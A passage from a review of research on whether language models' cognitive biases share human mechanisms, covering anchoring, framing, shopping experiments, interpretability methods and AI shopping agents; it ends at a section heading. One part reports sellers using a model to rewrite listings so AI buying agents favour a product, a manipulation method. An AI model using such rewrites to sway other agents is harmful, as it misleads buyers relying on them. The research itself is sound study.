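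A test of whether the model recognises an experiment should include prompts that give the experiment the wrong name as well as prompts that give the right one. Bose has proposed this but not yet tried it. For instance, the prompt could describe a framing problem as a study of anchoring. If the framing effect still appears, the model may be reacting to the idea of being in an experiment. If it appears only with the right name, the name itself is probably triggering the effect.

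Changing the payoffs is a good way to expose a memorised pattern, but testers also need to rule out simpler explanations. In Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game, several models agreed on a name immediately, which at first looked like recall of the published result. But every player had seen the same ten names in the same order. When each player saw them in a different order, most populations still agreed but took longer, so the shared order had helped them. Even swapping the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

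Testers should also count refusals separately, because if a model refuses more often in one condition than in another, the remaining answers are no longer comparable. In another of Bose's experiments, on dividing points between two groups, gpt-oss-120B refused up to 24% of the time, and the rate depended on the persona and on whether the prompt named the experiment. The software first recorded these refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise curly apostrophes.

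If a prompt includes a report of what people did, the tester should ask the model in some runs what the participants would choose and in others what it would choose itself. A model that gives the same answer to both questions may have taken the second as a request to imitate the participants. Comparing runs with and without an instruction to rely only on the report would then measure how much of the copying comes from following that instruction.

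## What would show a shared mechanism rather than imitation?

A model whose bias persists when the wording, scenario and payoffs change is probably not repeating a famous result, but it may still reach its answers differently from people. To claim that the two share a mechanism, a researcher has to define what counts as the same mechanism and then find an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results.

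### Three levels of explanation

In a 1982 book, the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full explanation of an information-processing system has three levels. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) summarises them as the computational level, which covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution looks like; the algorithmic level, which covers the procedure; and the implementation level, which covers the physical parts that carry it out.

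A calculator and a schoolchild can both add 47 and 38, but they use different procedures because the child works in tens and the calculator in binary. The same procedure can also run on very different hardware. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a program on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand.

Models and people differ physically, but they can easily face the same problem. For example, both may have to estimate an unknown quantity after seeing a number that might be a hint. But biases are errors, and a system's errors depend largely on the procedure it uses, so the claim that models share a mechanism with people is mainly a claim that they use the same procedure.

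Marr's scheme doesn't fit neural networks perfectly. We can read an ordinary program without knowing about the machine that runs it, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that neural networks blur the line between the procedure and its physical realisation. A claim about a shared procedure therefore has to be fairly general, such as "it starts from the anchor and adjusts away from it", which could be true of both a brain and a network.

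### From matching answers to matching process

The argument from human-like answers to a human-like process goes roughly like this:

1. People's answers in an experiment show a certain pattern.
2. A particular mental process produces that pattern in people.
3. A model's answers show the same pattern.
4. Only that process could produce the pattern.
5. Therefore the model has the process.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and many experiments do find matching answers. But more than one process could usually produce a given bias, and psychologists often disagree about which one does in people. *Whither symbols* makes the same objection to some theories of the human mind. Psychologists had taken certain human abilities as evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols. Modern neural networks behave in similar ways, which weakens that evidence.

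Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found a clear case of different processes behind similar answers. They had 110 people and many copies of two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between options A and B 100 times. The odds were not given at the start, but each choice was followed by feedback on what both options had paid.

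In one task, option A always gave 0 points, while B won 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points per round. Another task reversed the signs, so B usually lost 1 point but occasionally won 10, which made it slightly better than A on average. The models either saw the history as an ordinary conversation or received a full list of past results in every prompt. The last column of the table shows how often the models chose whichever option had given more points in the previous round, averaged over these two tasks and two others.

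| | Chose B when it had a rare loss | Chose B when it had a rare gain | Matched the last-round rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% | 67% |
| Gemini, conversation | 85% | 14% | 91% |
| Gemini, full list | 74% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini, conversation | 82% | 49% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini, full list | 90% | 33% | 82% |

Judging by the overall rates, both people and models seem to give rare events too little weight. But a player who followed the last-round rule, without weighing rare events at all, would also choose B about 90% of the time in the first task, because B pays more than A in 90% of rounds.

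The order of the choices helps distinguish a shared mechanism from imitation. The models reacted strongly to a rare event in the next round but hardly at all in the round after that. People were least sensitive to a rare event three rounds after it and then became gradually more sensitive, which Horowitz and Plonsky attribute to people looking for patterns in the results. Surprises also made people switch, even in the wrong direction. After option B lost 10 points, people who had just chosen option A switched to B 58% of the time, compared with 48% after B's usual small win, and none of the models showed this increase.

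The last-round rule doesn't explain everything the models did, either. When GPT-4o mini played the rare-gain task as a conversation, 92% of its choices matched a different rule, which is to switch options unless the last choice paid something. In that task A pays nothing and B usually loses, so a player following this rule alternates between them, and the model chose B 49% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, and a newer reasoning model might calculate the averages from the list.

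A mismatch like this is better evidence than a match, but it isn't conclusive. *Deflating Deflationism* warns that a system can have an ability and still fail a test of it for an unrelated reason. For example, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as separate letters.

### Anchoring as thinking that stops early

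To design a process test, researchers need a theory of what the human process responds to. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who see an anchor start from it, adjust their estimate step by step, and stop too soon. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, argue that stopping early can be sensible because thinking takes time. In their theory, people make about as many adjustments as would minimise the sum of two costs:

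total cost = cost of the expected error + cost of the time spent adjusting

Suppose the anchor is 20 minutes away from the right answer, each adjustment halves the remaining distance, and every minute of error loses 10 points. If each adjustment loses 30 points, the best number of adjustments is two, which loses 50 points for the remaining 5 minutes of error and 60 for the adjustments, or 110 in total. One adjustment would lose 130 and three would lose 115. If each adjustment loses only 10 points, the best number is four, and the final estimate is 1.25 minutes off. So the theory predicts that anchoring should increase with the penalty for time and decrease with the penalty for error.

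Lieder and colleagues tested this by asking 24 people to predict when a commuter's bus would leave. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. In some rounds participants lost 30 points for every second they took, and in some they lost points for errors. Participants had no anchor in the first experiment, so the researchers worked out their starting point from how their predictions changed with the true departure time:

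prediction = starting point + adjustment × (true time − starting point)

An adjustment of 0% means that people never left their starting point, and 100% means that they went all the way to the truth.

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

The changes are in the predicted directions. The sizes of the adjustments are harder to interpret, because departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster would fall short of 100%. People who aren't penalized for errors may also click anywhere. And as Lieder and colleagues acknowledge, an experiment with only two levels each of time and error penalties can't show whether people adjust gradually less as the time penalty rises or switch between a careful and a careless mode.

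A second experiment supplied anchors by asking whether the commuter would leave before or after a certain time. Costs again had effects in the predicted directions, but the anchors had little influence. The average prediction was 12.1 minutes with a high anchor and 10.0 minutes with a low one.

Other psychologists doubt that anchoring works this way in people. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time limits on anchoring. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. The anchors had a huge effect, with estimates about 1,570 km longer after high anchors than after low ones. A time limit cut the median time from 266 to 124 seconds but did not make the anchoring significantly stronger.

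These studies have weaknesses too. People with the time limit didn't report feeling more hurried than the others, nobody earned a reward for accuracy, and anchoring was inconsistent or absent in two of the four studies. Röseler and colleagues object that the bus task is so unlike a normal anchoring experiment that its effects may not be anchoring. The dispute matters for language models because researchers can't show that a model shares a human process that psychologists haven't identified.

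If the theory is right about people, a model with the same mechanism should adjust how long it reasons to the penalties for time and errors. For a reasoning model, the natural equivalent of time is the number of tokens it writes before answering. If it loses points for each token, it should reason less and answer closer to the anchor. If it loses more points for errors, it should reason for longer and move further away. Interrupting its reasoning early should also leave the estimate closer to the anchor. Testers would need to count the tokens, since a model could read the token penalty as a request to act like a careless person and give a biased answer without reasoning any less.

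A standard model that answers directly can't fit the theory, because it passes every token through the same number of layers whatever is at stake and can't stop sooner when time matters more. If it anchors, some other process must be the cause.

No study of anchoring in language models seems to have varied the two costs as Lieder and colleagues did. The closest, *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, varied how long models could reason. The theory predicts that anchoring should fade with more reasoning, but it was as strong at the greatest amount of reasoning observed as with none. This counts against the theory as an account of those models, although most of them reasoned only briefly.

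Researchers have begun applying related ideas to models' reasoning in general. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) examines longer reasoning as a rational use of limited resources. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing a model's reasoning budget doesn't change how closely its thinking effort tracks people's, and cautions that token count is only a coarse measure of computation.

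### Buying a treat or a necessity

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, carried out the largest process test so far, on shopping. They tested a theory that Andrei Shleifer and three other economists developed to explain human choices. According to the theory, people first decide what kind of situation they are in by comparing it with similar ones they remember. This then changes which features they pay attention to. In a farm shop, a jar of jam may seem like a treat, so the buyer attends to quality. In a convenience store it may seem like a staple, so the buyer attends to the price. The value of a product is:

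value = (weight on quality × quality) − (weight on price × price)

One pair in the test is a basic battery-powered toothbrush for about $8 and a rechargeable one for about $25. Suppose their quality scores are 30 and 55 out of 100. A practical shopper might put a weight of 0.5 on quality and 1 on price. The basic brush is then worth 15 − 8 = 7 and the rechargeable one 27.5 − 25 = 2.5, so the shopper buys the basic one. Someone looking for a treat might put a weight of 1 on quality and 0.5 on price. The basic brush is then worth 30 − 4 = 26 and the rechargeable one 55 − 12.5 = 42.5, so this shopper buys the rechargeable one.

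A model could make the same switch without changing its weights. The word "treat" might add 10 points to the value of any expensive option, which would raise the rechargeable brush from 2.5 to 12.5, enough to beat the basic one. Changing the price can distinguish these explanations. Each extra dollar lowers the rechargeable brush's value by 0.5 if the weights have changed, but still by 1 if the model has only added a bonus.

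Sun and colleagues therefore varied the price and quality of the more expensive product in about 140,000 questions covering 100 products. They used five pairs of cues to suggest a treat or a practical purchase. In one pair, the shopper had earned a small reward or was making an ordinary purchase, and in another, the shopper was paying with a gift card or from a checking account. The 12 models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from 2026, and several small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models from 2025.

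Every model chose the more expensive product more often when the cue suggested a treat, and on average the models were more than twice as likely to choose it. The reward cue raised these choices the most, by 248%, and the gift card cue raised them the least, by 36%.

The changes in sensitivity were much less human-like. Sun and colleagues could measure them in only ten models, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash don't provide the probabilities of their answers. They tested five pairs of cues on each model, giving 50 combinations. In 26% of these, the treat cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as the theory predicts. In 12% both changes went the wrong way, and in 62% only one went the right way. If a coin toss had decided the direction of each change, about 25% of the combinations would have matched the theory on both.

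However, the models responded sensibly to price and quality, so they were not choosing at random. Doubling the price of the more expensive product relative to the cheaper one made models choose it 15 percentage points less often on average, while doubling its relative quality made them choose it 44 points more often. The cues didn't change these responses in a consistent way.

Requiring both changes may be too strict. The treat cue only has to raise the weight on quality relative to the weight on price, which can happen even if both weights rise, so some of the 62% could still fit the formula. A more serious problem is that Sun and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions. Their predictions come from the theory and earlier studies, so we don't know how many people would pass the test that most of the models failed. The conclusion that models and people decide by different mechanisms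 depends on the theory being right about people.

The models did better on the theory's first step, deciding what kind of situation they are in. Sun and colleagues showed seven of the models eight example purchases before a neutral question. The models chose the more expensive product 49% of the time when all eight purchases were practical and 74% of the time when all eight were treats. Cues also had the strongest effects on products that were not clearly treats or necessities. This fits the theory, but a good shopping assistant might do the same if it inferred from the examples that the user likes to spend money. Sun and colleagues suggest that guesses about the user may also explain why the most advanced models were the most sensitive to context.

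Reasoning helped only when the cue almost explicitly stated what to focus on. With reasoning switched on, all four Qwen3 models showed both predicted changes when the cue described the shopper as focused on the experience of using the product. The other cues had inconsistent effects. These models can apparently change their weighting when instructed to, but don't reliably do so when they have to infer it from the situation.

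### When people have too much on their minds

If a bias comes from limited attention or memory, giving people more to keep in mind should strengthen it. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested this in 1,648 people and then asked seven models to answer as those people would.

Each participant talked to a chatbot before making a decision. In the simple conversation, the chatbot asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. In the complex one, participants compared several performers and had to remember the details of the last performer. The chatbot described some performers only in relation to others ("earns half the pay of the first artist"). People rated the complex conversation as considerably more demanding.

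The table shows the sizes of four biases in people and in GPT-4.1 (2025), which received the participant's details and conversation but no instruction to be biased. Sizes are given as Cohen's h, which compares two percentages. An h of 0.2 is roughly the difference between 50% and 60%, and 0.73 is roughly the difference between 50% and 83%.

| Bias | People, simple | People, complex | GPT-4.1, simple | GPT-4.1, complex |
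|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: lives saved or lost | 0.21 | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.45 |
| Framing: distance in miles or minutes | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Framing: travel choice with or without an environmental message | 0.23 | 0.57 | 2.22 | 1.98 |
| Status quo: dividing a budget | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.50 | 0.89 |

The complex conversation significantly strengthened two of the three framing effects in people and had no clear effect on their status quo bias. In GPT-4.1, it strengthened only one of those two and greatly weakened status quo bias. Most of the model's biases were also much larger than people's.

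Across all six problems in the study, the changes in GPT-4.1's biases correlated at 0.60 with the changes in people's, which is not statistically significant with so few problems. Telling the model to be highly susceptible to biases raised the correlation to 0.77, but the model then showed biases where people had none. For GPT-5 (2025), without that instruction, the correlation was −0.77, so its biases tended to change in the opposite direction from people's. These results give little support to the claim in Pilli and Nallur's abstract that the models reproduced the effects of mental load.

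Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the models were asked to predict what people would choose. A model might succeed by knowing that busy people are more easily swayed. A failure would not be surprising either, because a person has to hold the details about the performers in limited memory, whereas a model can look back at them in the prompt. A fairer test would first need something that overloads a model the way the complex conversation overloads a person.

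### Is human judgment imitation too?

*Deflating Deflationism* questions the contrast between imitation and a real mental process. It argues that saying a model merely predicts the next word doesn't explain how the model does so. Predicting what follows "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and a model could learn to solve it by doing arithmetic. An explanation in terms of word prediction may be compatible with one in terms of reasoning, just as an explanation of someone's behaviour in terms of neurons may be compatible with one in terms of beliefs. "Next-word prediction" also fits any output, so it can't be used to predict what a model will do.

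This part of the reply is convincing. Even surface imitation requires a mechanism, and calling an answer imitation doesn't identify it. But that mechanism need not be the human one. An actor crying on stage and a mourner at a funeral both have some internal process that produces tears, but we expect the actor to stop when the play ends.

*Deflating Deflationism* also points out that people rely heavily on imitation, even for abilities as sophisticated as creativity. This argument is much stronger for fairness than for anchoring. People plausibly learn from others that an equal split is fair. If a person splits money equally because of that norm, a model that learned the norm from text may share part of the person's process, although the model loses nothing by giving. But nobody teaches people to let a wheel of fortune influence their estimates, so a model that copied this habit from text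 would have acquired it differently and might apply it in different situations.

The answer also depends on how precisely we define the process. *Deflating Deflationism* uses belief as an example. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts something they believe. If that discomfort is part of believing something, a system that can't feel it has no beliefs. But on a very loose definition, even a chess computer has beliefs.

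The shopping experiment has the same ambiguity. The models seem to share the process with people if it consists only of recognising the kind of situation and choosing accordingly, but most of them don't if it also includes shifting attention from price to quality. A seller who knew only that the first description was true could predict that a model would buy more expensive products as treats, but not how far the price could rise before it stopped buying them.

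## What do the models' internal computations show?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, so researchers can record its internal activity while it answers, change part of that activity, and see whether the answer changes. They have done this for anchoring, for decisions about sharing money and, less convincingly, for several other biases.

### Three ways to look inside

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Every component adds its result to the token's list, so the result can affect any component in a later layer.

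Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal activity on one prompt with its activity on another. Suppose a model estimates 20 after reading that a wheel stopped at 10, and 40 after reading that it stopped at 65. A researcher can rerun the first prompt with one component's output copied from the second run. If the estimate rises to 35, that component carries much of the anchor's effect.

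A circuit is a small set of components, or of connections between them, that carries an effect. Patching every connection would take too long, so researchers usually estimate each one's importance. They multiply how much its activity differs between the two prompts by how sensitive the answer is to that activity. Then they keep the highest-ranked few percent and use patching to measure how much of the effect these account for.

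Steering adds a fixed pattern, called a direction, to the activity while the model runs, as Tak and colleagues did with fear:

new activity = old activity + α × direction

The direction is usually the difference between the model's activity on two kinds of prompt. The number α sets how strongly the model is pushed in that direction, and a negative α pushes it the opposite way.

### The path of an anchor

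*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice ones with nine numbers as options. For one question, the correct answer is 27 days, and the options include a low anchor of 15 and a high anchor of 49. Each prompt began with a slot machine that had stopped on one of the anchors. A control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs. The paper tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all from 2024.

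The researchers measured the anchor's pull by comparing two of the options:

m = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

These are the raw scores that the network computes before it converts them to probabilities. The anchor lowered m in every model, by an average of between 0.12 points (base Llama, low anchors) and 7.10 points (tuned Qwen, high anchors). A fall of 0.12 reduces the odds of the correct option against the anchor by about 11%, while a fall of 7.10 divides them by about 1,200.

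To test a circuit, the researchers ran the control prompt, left the circuit's activity alone, and replaced all other activity with that from the anchored prompt. They then calculated how much of the anchor's effect the circuit had prevented:

faithfulness = (m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) / (m for the control prompt − m with nothing kept)

Suppose m is 4 for the control prompt and 1 when all the activity comes from the anchored prompt. If keeping 5% of the connections at their control values raises m to 3.4, faithfulness is (3.4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.8, which means that doing so removes 80% of the anchor's effect on m.

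Faithfulness, averaged over circuits of different sizes, was 0.92 to 0.97 for the best way of ranking connections and 0.36 to 0.71 for the methods that ranked whole components. Random sets of connections scored about 0.25 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that pathways between components explain anchoring better than isolated "biased" components do. But connections also do better than components on other tasks, partly because they are a finer unit, so we can learn little about anchoring in particular from this result.

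Models seem to use much the same pathways whether an anchor pulls their estimates up or down. The top 5% of connections for low anchors and the top 5% for high anchors overlapped by about two-thirds, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Circuits found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other, with scores of 0.93 to 0.98.

Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. The base and tuned versions of a model shared about 65% of their top connections, but small circuits did not always transfer between them. When tested on low anchors in base Qwen, a 5% circuit found in that model had a faithfulness of 0.92, while one found in the tuned version had a faithfulness of 0.29. Transfer was better for high anchors. These results are consistent with pretraining creating a bias and later training altering it, but two model families are too few to establish that.

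These circuits explain changes in m, which are not quite the same as anchoring. The correlation between the fall in m and the shift in the model's average estimate ranged from 0.18, for tuned Llama with high anchors, to 0.75. When the researchers offered two options instead of nine, a high anchor pushed tuned Qwen's answers away from it, so the same circuit may not explain what happens when a model writes its own estimate.

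### Is anchoring shallow?

Huang and colleagues looked for the layers where the anchor matters, using ten questions on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had shown anchoring. They ran each question normally, then again with random noise added to key words, including the anchor and the subject of the question. In further runs they kept the noise but restored the normal activity for one word at one layer. The closer this brought the model's answer probabilities back to normal, the more that word mattered at that layer.

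The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and even there they mattered no more than the subject of the question. The model's own earlier reply of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the network is combining tokens into meanings.

The circuit study's results are partly consistent with this. The important connections were concentrated in earlier layers in the Llama models, but in middle and later layers in the Qwen models.

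There is also a more ordinary explanation for the early effect. Once attention heads have copied the anchor to later tokens, activity at the anchor's own position stops mattering, even if later layers are still computing the estimate at other positions. Unlike swapping a high anchor for a low one, adding noise to the anchor measures how much the model relies on that word for any purpose.

Huang and colleagues see a partial analogy with selective accessibility, a theory the psychologists Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed in 1997 as an alternative to adjustment. It holds that comparing a quantity with an anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. For example, wondering whether a river is longer than 5,000 km makes you think of what you know about long rivers. The tracing shows when the anchor words matter but not which facts they bring up, so it doesn't favour either theory.

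### How stable are circuits?

The overlap between the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits would be more informative if circuits for unrelated tasks overlapped much less. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this on five small models with six tasks, including addition and science questions. When they built circuits from whole components, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit.

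One study compared circuits from different tasks and found an average overlap of 0.56, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. On the same measure, the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits in the anchoring study overlapped by 0.49 to 0.55. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the anchoring circuits consist of connections rather than components. Still, the anchoring study compared its circuits only with random ones, so some of the pathway shared by the low-anchor and high-anchor circuits may be what the model uses for any multiple-choice question.

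The method also affects which circuit a researcher finds. In Li and Subramani's tests, two ranking methods produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, which was lower than the overlap between circuits that one method produced for different tasks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested the type of ranking used in the anchoring study and found that small changes to the examples or settings produced very different circuits.

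Rewording a prompt can also change the circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that, as a result, nobody can reliably predict what steering a circuit will do when the wording is unfamiliar. This makes it harder to test whether a bias has the same cause in new situations. If a circuit found with questions about rivers fails on questions about prices, the model may be handling prices differently, or the circuit may have been unreliable to begin with.

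### Features that change how much a model gives

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, examined the internal computations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) while it played the dictator game. Two prompts differed only in whether they called the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% with the "generous" prompt, 22.1% with the "selfish" prompt, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word.

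The researchers analysed the activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of numbers as a mixture of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Features are usually easier to interpret than the raw numbers because many respond to a recognisable topic. From more than eight million features, the researchers picked the 2,048 that best captured the difference between the two prompts and did so consistently across changes in the wording and the amount of money.

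They then sorted these features by the tasks that activated them. They labelled 328 features "System 2" because these were relatively more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning, and 327 "System 1" because these were relatively more active on quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. Under the generous prompt, giving System 2 features the values they had under the selfish prompt cut the amount given by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the prompts. Doing the same with System 1 features cut it by 1.0 point, and with a random sample of the unclassified features by 0.6 points.

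The effect carried over to other games. The researchers combined the System 1 and System 2 features into one direction and used it to steer the model under prompts that described it as neither generous nor selfish. As the investor in the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Steering also changed its offers in the ultimatum game and its contributions to a common pot, but had almost no effect on its numerical answers to three trick questions.

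This is good evidence that one internal cause can influence several kinds of sharing, but it is less clear that the cause has anything to do with altruism. The researchers interpreted the features by the words they make more likely, such as "split", "50" and "zero". When the answer is a number of dollars from 0 to 100, a feature that promotes "50" or "zero" may simply be representing the answer. Such a feature would also tend to be active on arithmetic problems, which were among the tasks used to identify System 2 features.

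The ultimatum game adds to this doubt. Steering towards generosity also raised the lowest offer the model would accept, although a more generous player should be willing to accept less. A preference for equal splits would explain this, but so would a push towards the number 50. The trick questions don't rule out such a push, because each has a definite answer that may be harder to shift than an open choice. A stricter test would be to ask the model to divide 100 chairs between two rooms.

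Zhang and colleagues also found far more features linked to negative words, such as "sad" and "hate", than to positive ones, and suggest that the negative features may relate to avoiding feelings like guilt. But changing the features linked to sentiment had little effect on giving. They acknowledge that their labels for the features don't establish a human-like process. The study also doesn't show whether the model gives money to please the user, because its prompts varied the player's character but not whether the user would approve.

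### Detecting and steering other biases

*CogBias* covers four families of bias: judgment biases such as anchoring, sensitivity to how information is presented, social stereotypes, and response habits such as picking the first option. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B (both 2024) to tell biased conditions from unbiased ones. The first probes were more than 99% accurate, even at the start of the network, where the model has barely processed the text. The researchers realised that the probes were detecting an instruction to avoid bias, which only one of the conditions contained.

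They then put similar guidance in both conditions. For judgment biases, one version described mental shortcuts as efficient and reasonable, and the other warned that they can cause errors. The new probes were still 97.8% accurate on average, which the researchers take as evidence that the models represent the biases internally. However, a probe could succeed just by detecting which guidance was in the prompt, whether or not the model's answer was biased. Near-perfect accuracy across the layers had revealed this kind of problem in the first probes, and for judgment biases the new probes still averaged 99.8%.

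The researchers also used the differences in activity between these conditions to steer the models away from bias. At the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. As a check, they repeated the steering with random directions. The table shows the average change in the bias score (the share of biased answers) at a steering strength of 1.5.

| Bias family | Llama, learned direction | Llama, random | Qwen, learned direction | Qwen, random |
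|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | −0.121 | −0.111 | −0.120 | −0.123 |
| Presentation | −0.116 | −0.087 | −0.117 | −0.100 |
| Stereotypes | −0.118 | −0.100 | −0.119 | −0.114 |
| Response habits | −0.130 | −0.145 | −0.120 | −0.122 |

None of the eight differences between learned and random directions is statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that this is consistent with a general disruption of the model, but note that the learned directions did slightly better overall.

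The side effects also suggest disruption. On 25 tests of other abilities, Qwen lost 19.0 points on average when steered against judgment biases, including 50.5 points on a test of medical knowledge. Llama lost less than 1 point, but at a strength of only 0.1, which reduced its bias by 5% to 9%. The larger reductions in Llama required strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. In a preliminary check with ten easy questions, such as naming the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1 or above. Steering at these strengths may therefore reduce biased answers only because the model can no longer answer sensibly.

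### Comparing a network with a person

Studying models' internal computations could still show whether anchoring has the same cause in trivia questions and in bargaining, which behaviour leaves open. Researchers could find a circuit that produces anchoring on trivia questions, then disable it while the model bargains. If a high opening price no longer affected the model's offers, but the model otherwise bargained as well as before, the cause would probably be the same. As a control, researchers would also need to disable a circuit used for an unrelated task.

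A similar test could check whether a model shows a framing effect because it recognises the experiment in the prompt. Researchers could measure how naming the experiment changes the model's activity, then subtract that change when the prompt doesn't give the name. If this removed the framing effect but subtracting a random direction did not, the model probably recognised the experiment without being told.

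No such experiment can show that a model and a person have the same circuit, because nobody has traced anchoring or generosity through the human brain in comparable detail. But the two theories of anchoring make different predictions about what happens inside a model. If the model adjusts from the anchor, the estimate researchers can read from its middle layers should start near the anchor and move away from it in later layers. If selective accessibility describes the model better, a high anchor should first strengthen features for facts that fit a high answer, such as facts about long rivers. Either result would show which theory better describes the model, though psychologists still disagree about which is true of people.

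## Do these findings predict how AI agents buy, sell and bargain?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act for someone, for example by searching a shop, paying for a product or making an offer. How well experiments on people predict its behaviour depends on why models give human-like answers.

If models' biases come from the same mechanism as people's, findings about people should also apply to models in new markets. For example, an agent that anchors because it stops thinking early should bargain worse when its owner limits its reasoning to save money. If models instead imitate human text, they should act like people in settings that resemble that text, such as a web page full of reviews and "best seller" labels. Imitation gives no particular reason to expect human behaviour from an agent that reads a raw data file of prices, so researchers would need to measure how it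 behaves there.

Under either explanation, the direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. Anyone could guess that a shopping agent will prefer a higher rating, but a seller deciding whether to cut a price needs to know how much the agent values that rating.

### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to measure what influences AI agents' purchases. An agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and has to buy one for a shopper who hasn't stated any requirements. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, a program created 500 versions of the page by randomly shuffling the products, changing their prices, ratings and review counts, and adding labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". If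 a product sells better in the top row, the row must be the reason, because better products are no more likely to appear there.

The researchers then fitted a logit choice rule. This is the formula for noisy choice that Ge and colleagues used, but with scores for eight products instead of values for two gambles:

probability of buying A = e^(score of A) / sum of e^(score) over all eight products

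Adding b to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen over any other product by e^b. The table converts the fitted scores for three 2025 models into these multipliers.

| Change to a product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 3.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| First column instead of fourth | 0.7 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Second column instead of fourth | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
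| "Overall Pick" label | 2.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| "Sponsored" label | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Price doubled | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Much of this is what research on human shoppers would predict. All three models preferred cheaper and better-rated products, gave more weight to the shop's endorsement than to advertising, and favoured the top row. But that research does not predict which columns each model would favour. GPT-4.1 favoured the first, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the last two. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would buy the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the one in the second column of the top row about 27% of the time.

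Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but a price rise of only 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When products differ in many ways, it is hard to call a preference for one column a mistake, so Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with a right answer. When the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the higher-rated listing 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time. GPT-4.1 also failed to choose a slightly cheaper listing in about 9% of trials.

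Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to put price first made them much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but some position bias remained. The bias also remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list of the kind a shop might send directly to an agent, so it doesn't come from how the models read images. With the list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Few people have shopped from such a list, so the models probably didn't learn this bias from descriptions of shoppers. It looks more like the general tendency to pick options by position that models also show in multiple-choice tests.

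Sellers can exploit the agents' preferences without lowering prices. In another experiment, a second model received the page and each product's share of sales, then rewrote one product's description without inventing features. The rewrite raised that product's share by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. Only one of the eight sellers on each page had this help, and the gains might largely cancel out if all of them did.

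### After the next update

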